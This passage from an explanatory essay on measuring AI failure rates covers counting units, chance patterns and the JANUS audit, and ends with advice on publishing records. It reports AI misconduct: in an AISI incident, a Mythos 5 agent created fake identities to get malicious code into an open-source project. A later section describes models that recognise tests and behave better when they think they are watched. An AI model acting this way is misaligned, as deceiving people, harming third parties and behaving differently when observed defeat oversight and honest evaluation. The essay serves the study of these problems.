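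The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that at 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR published all three figures and considers none of them a robust measurement. Reporting them this way is more useful to readers than giving a single number would have been.

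A developer can also prevent a result from being published. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It describes the review as a check for confidential material and says the review changed no conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. If developers used such rights to block unfavorable results, the published failure rates would be too low on average, even if each one were accurate.

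### Actions, runs or incidents?

The unit of counting can change the picture even when nobody disputes the facts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. Some agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The breakdown by model follows from its figures:

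| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 6 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10 (8%)** | **19** | **16** |

On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the technical report that mentions 19 instances across 122 attempts. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, about twice the share of runs in which any action occurred, because some runs had more than one. Sixteen actions per 100 runs is a valid rate but not a probability, and it could exceed 100 per 100 runs if agents acted often enough.

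Counting actions also makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. The 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project, which included creating fake identities to win over the maintainer. Counting runs instead understates that effort, because a run with one minor action counts just as much.

The 8% is an average over seven models, so more runs of the five that didn't misbehave would lower it without making any model safer. Its standard 95% interval, 4.5–14.4%, assumes independent runs, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't solve the task as intended. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions, so excluding the misconfigured runs would not remove all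 the misbehavior.

The run is the right unit for measuring how likely a run is to go wrong, with a separate rate for each model. Actions are better for describing how much an agent did once it had started going wrong. AISI gives both counts and says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### Patterns that appear by chance

To find where failures occur, evaluators might compare long prompts with short ones, then compare prompts by topic, language and wording until one group stands out. With enough groups, one will stand out by chance, and its measured failure rate will be too high because the evaluators picked it for being high.

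*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. The auditor fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors, and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between examples that have it and examples that don't. It also makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the discovery examples. A decoy covers as many examples as the original property but has no connection to the errors, so any difference in error rate it shows is due to chance.

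Suppose there are 40 properties and 200 decoys, and the auditor considers a threshold of 15 percentage points. If ten decoys (5%) pass, about two of the 40 properties should pass by chance. If eight properties pass, an estimated 25% of these findings are false. If two decoys (1%) and five properties pass at 25 points, 0.4 properties would be expected to pass by chance, and the estimate falls to 0.4 / 5, or 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%.

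The properties that passed are then tested on the holdout set. The same group must again have the higher error rate, by at least ten points. Because the holdout examples weren't used to select the properties, they give a fairer measure of each difference in error rates.

In an analysis of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions from LongBench v2, a reading test, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of ten points or more. Only one of these differences was larger than those of 95% of the decoys, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set. The holdout check alone would have left three of the 20. In a separate test that the researchers built to be harder when the model had to look up more tables, JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which were versions of that difficulty.

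The researchers also measured how often JANUS reports false patterns. They shuffled the errors among the examples without changing the examples' properties, so any pattern found was false, and repeated the audit 50,000 times. In the main LongBench set-up, 8.5% of the JANUS audits produced at least one false pattern, down from 23% before the holdout check. For the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for multiple testing, the figure was 1.4% with the same holdout check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 roughly halved JANUS's rate. The decoys therefore have no demonstrated advantage over the standard method, though they make the logic easier to follow.

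Neither method confirmed any patterns on the study's two public benchmarks, which is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

An evaluator should shuffle whole prompts, keeping each prompt's ten responses together. In the invented evaluation, a meaningless property that covers half the prompts has about a 28% chance of splitting the eight worst prompts six to two or more unevenly. A six–two split gives failure rates of roughly 6.5% and 2.5%, each from 1,000 responses. Under a test that treats the responses as independent, that difference would look like overwhelming evidence that the property matters.

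Neither decoys nor a holdout set can catch a detector's systematic mistakes. If the detector tends to mistakenly flag long refusals, "long response" will predict flags in both the discovery and holdout sets, and JANUS will confirm a pattern caused by the detector's mistakes.

### A model that recognises the test

Suppose the invented chatbot recognises half of the test prompts as tests. It fails in 1% of its responses to those prompts and 8% of its responses to the rest, so its true failure rate on the test is 4.5%. Ordinary users, whose requests don't look like tests, would see a rate of 8%. Correcting for detector errors can't recover the 8%, because even trusted labels and a perfect detector would give 4.5%, the correct rate for the test responses.

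Models can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a simple measure of six open-weight models' internal activity to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, a judge found that at least 94% of each model's responses showed no sign of having noticed a test. The AUROC scores come from each model's best layer, which inflates them. Benchmark questions also differ from real messages in style as well as purpose, so the internal signal may partly reflect style.

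Counting the responses in which a model mentions being tested can make evaluation awareness appear to fall when it has risen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two versions of Claude Opus. The rate at which the model identified evaluations when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% in version 4.5 to 45.5% in version 4.6, while spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

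It is less settled whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing group, in which removing models' awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. The two findings are compatible if such statements are a poor sign of whether a model recognises a test, as the Claude figures suggest.

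A test can also inflate the failure rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This might apply to the agents in AISI's incident. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, so their failure rate in the test could be higher or lower than in use.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used real coding sessions from inside the institute to check whether models could tell them from test scenarios. The researchers expect some recognition to remain, because a high-stakes task that nobody gives to models in practice looks like a test however realistic the details are. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real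 traffic. A higher rate in evaluations is a warning, but the report notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### What readers need to recompute a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks often leave the calculation of their success rates out of the published code. Readers usually can't correct a flawed comparison unless the researchers logged their data in detail. Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum record that another researcher would need, and the table adapts their list to the invented evaluation.

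| Item | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure | The written rule, with borderline examples |
| Prompt selection | Where the 200 prompts came from, and whether anyone added or removed any after seeing responses |
| Repeats | Ten responses per prompt with no early stopping, plus the model version, system instructions and sampling settings |
| Aggregation rule | Share of single responses, and whether the evaluator chose it in advance |
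| Detector | Version, instructions, settings and threshold, and any part it played in choosing prompts or responses |
| Measured errors | 85 of 100 failures and 12 of 400 non-failures flagged, on this chatbot's own responses, and who labelled them |
| Exclusions | The number of responses left out, with the reason for each |
| Raw verdicts | One row per response: prompt, try number, verdict and any human label |

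The last item is the most useful. With 2,000 rows, a reader can recalculate the rate under any rule and see how much it changes when exclusions count as failures. If the responses contain dangerous text, an evaluator can publish the rows without them. Outsiders then can't check the verdicts, so the evaluator may need to show the responses to a trusted reviewer.

Most of this record takes little extra work because the software produces it anyway, but the labels take much more. If a person needs two minutes per response, labeling 500 responses takes about 17 hours for one chatbot, and labeling 500 from each of seven chatbots takes nearly 120. Publishing the prompts also makes the test less valuable, since developers can then train on them.

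Exploratory testing doesn't need most of this. Someone who wants to know whether a system can fail at all may pick the most promising prompts, set a low threshold and stop at the first success. These choices save time, though they would make any failure rate calculated from the results unreliable. The tester still has to keep the prompt, the settings and the full response, and have a person confirm the failure. AISI could not say how likely its agents' behaviour was elsewhere, but it described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", which was reason enough to tighten its controls on internet access.

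Keeping the full record becomes worth the effort when someone wants to publish a percentage or claim that one system is safer than another. Failures found during exploration can still suggest what kinds of prompt to include. The evaluator should then write new prompts of those kinds and collect fresh responses, since the original examples are in the data only because they failed.
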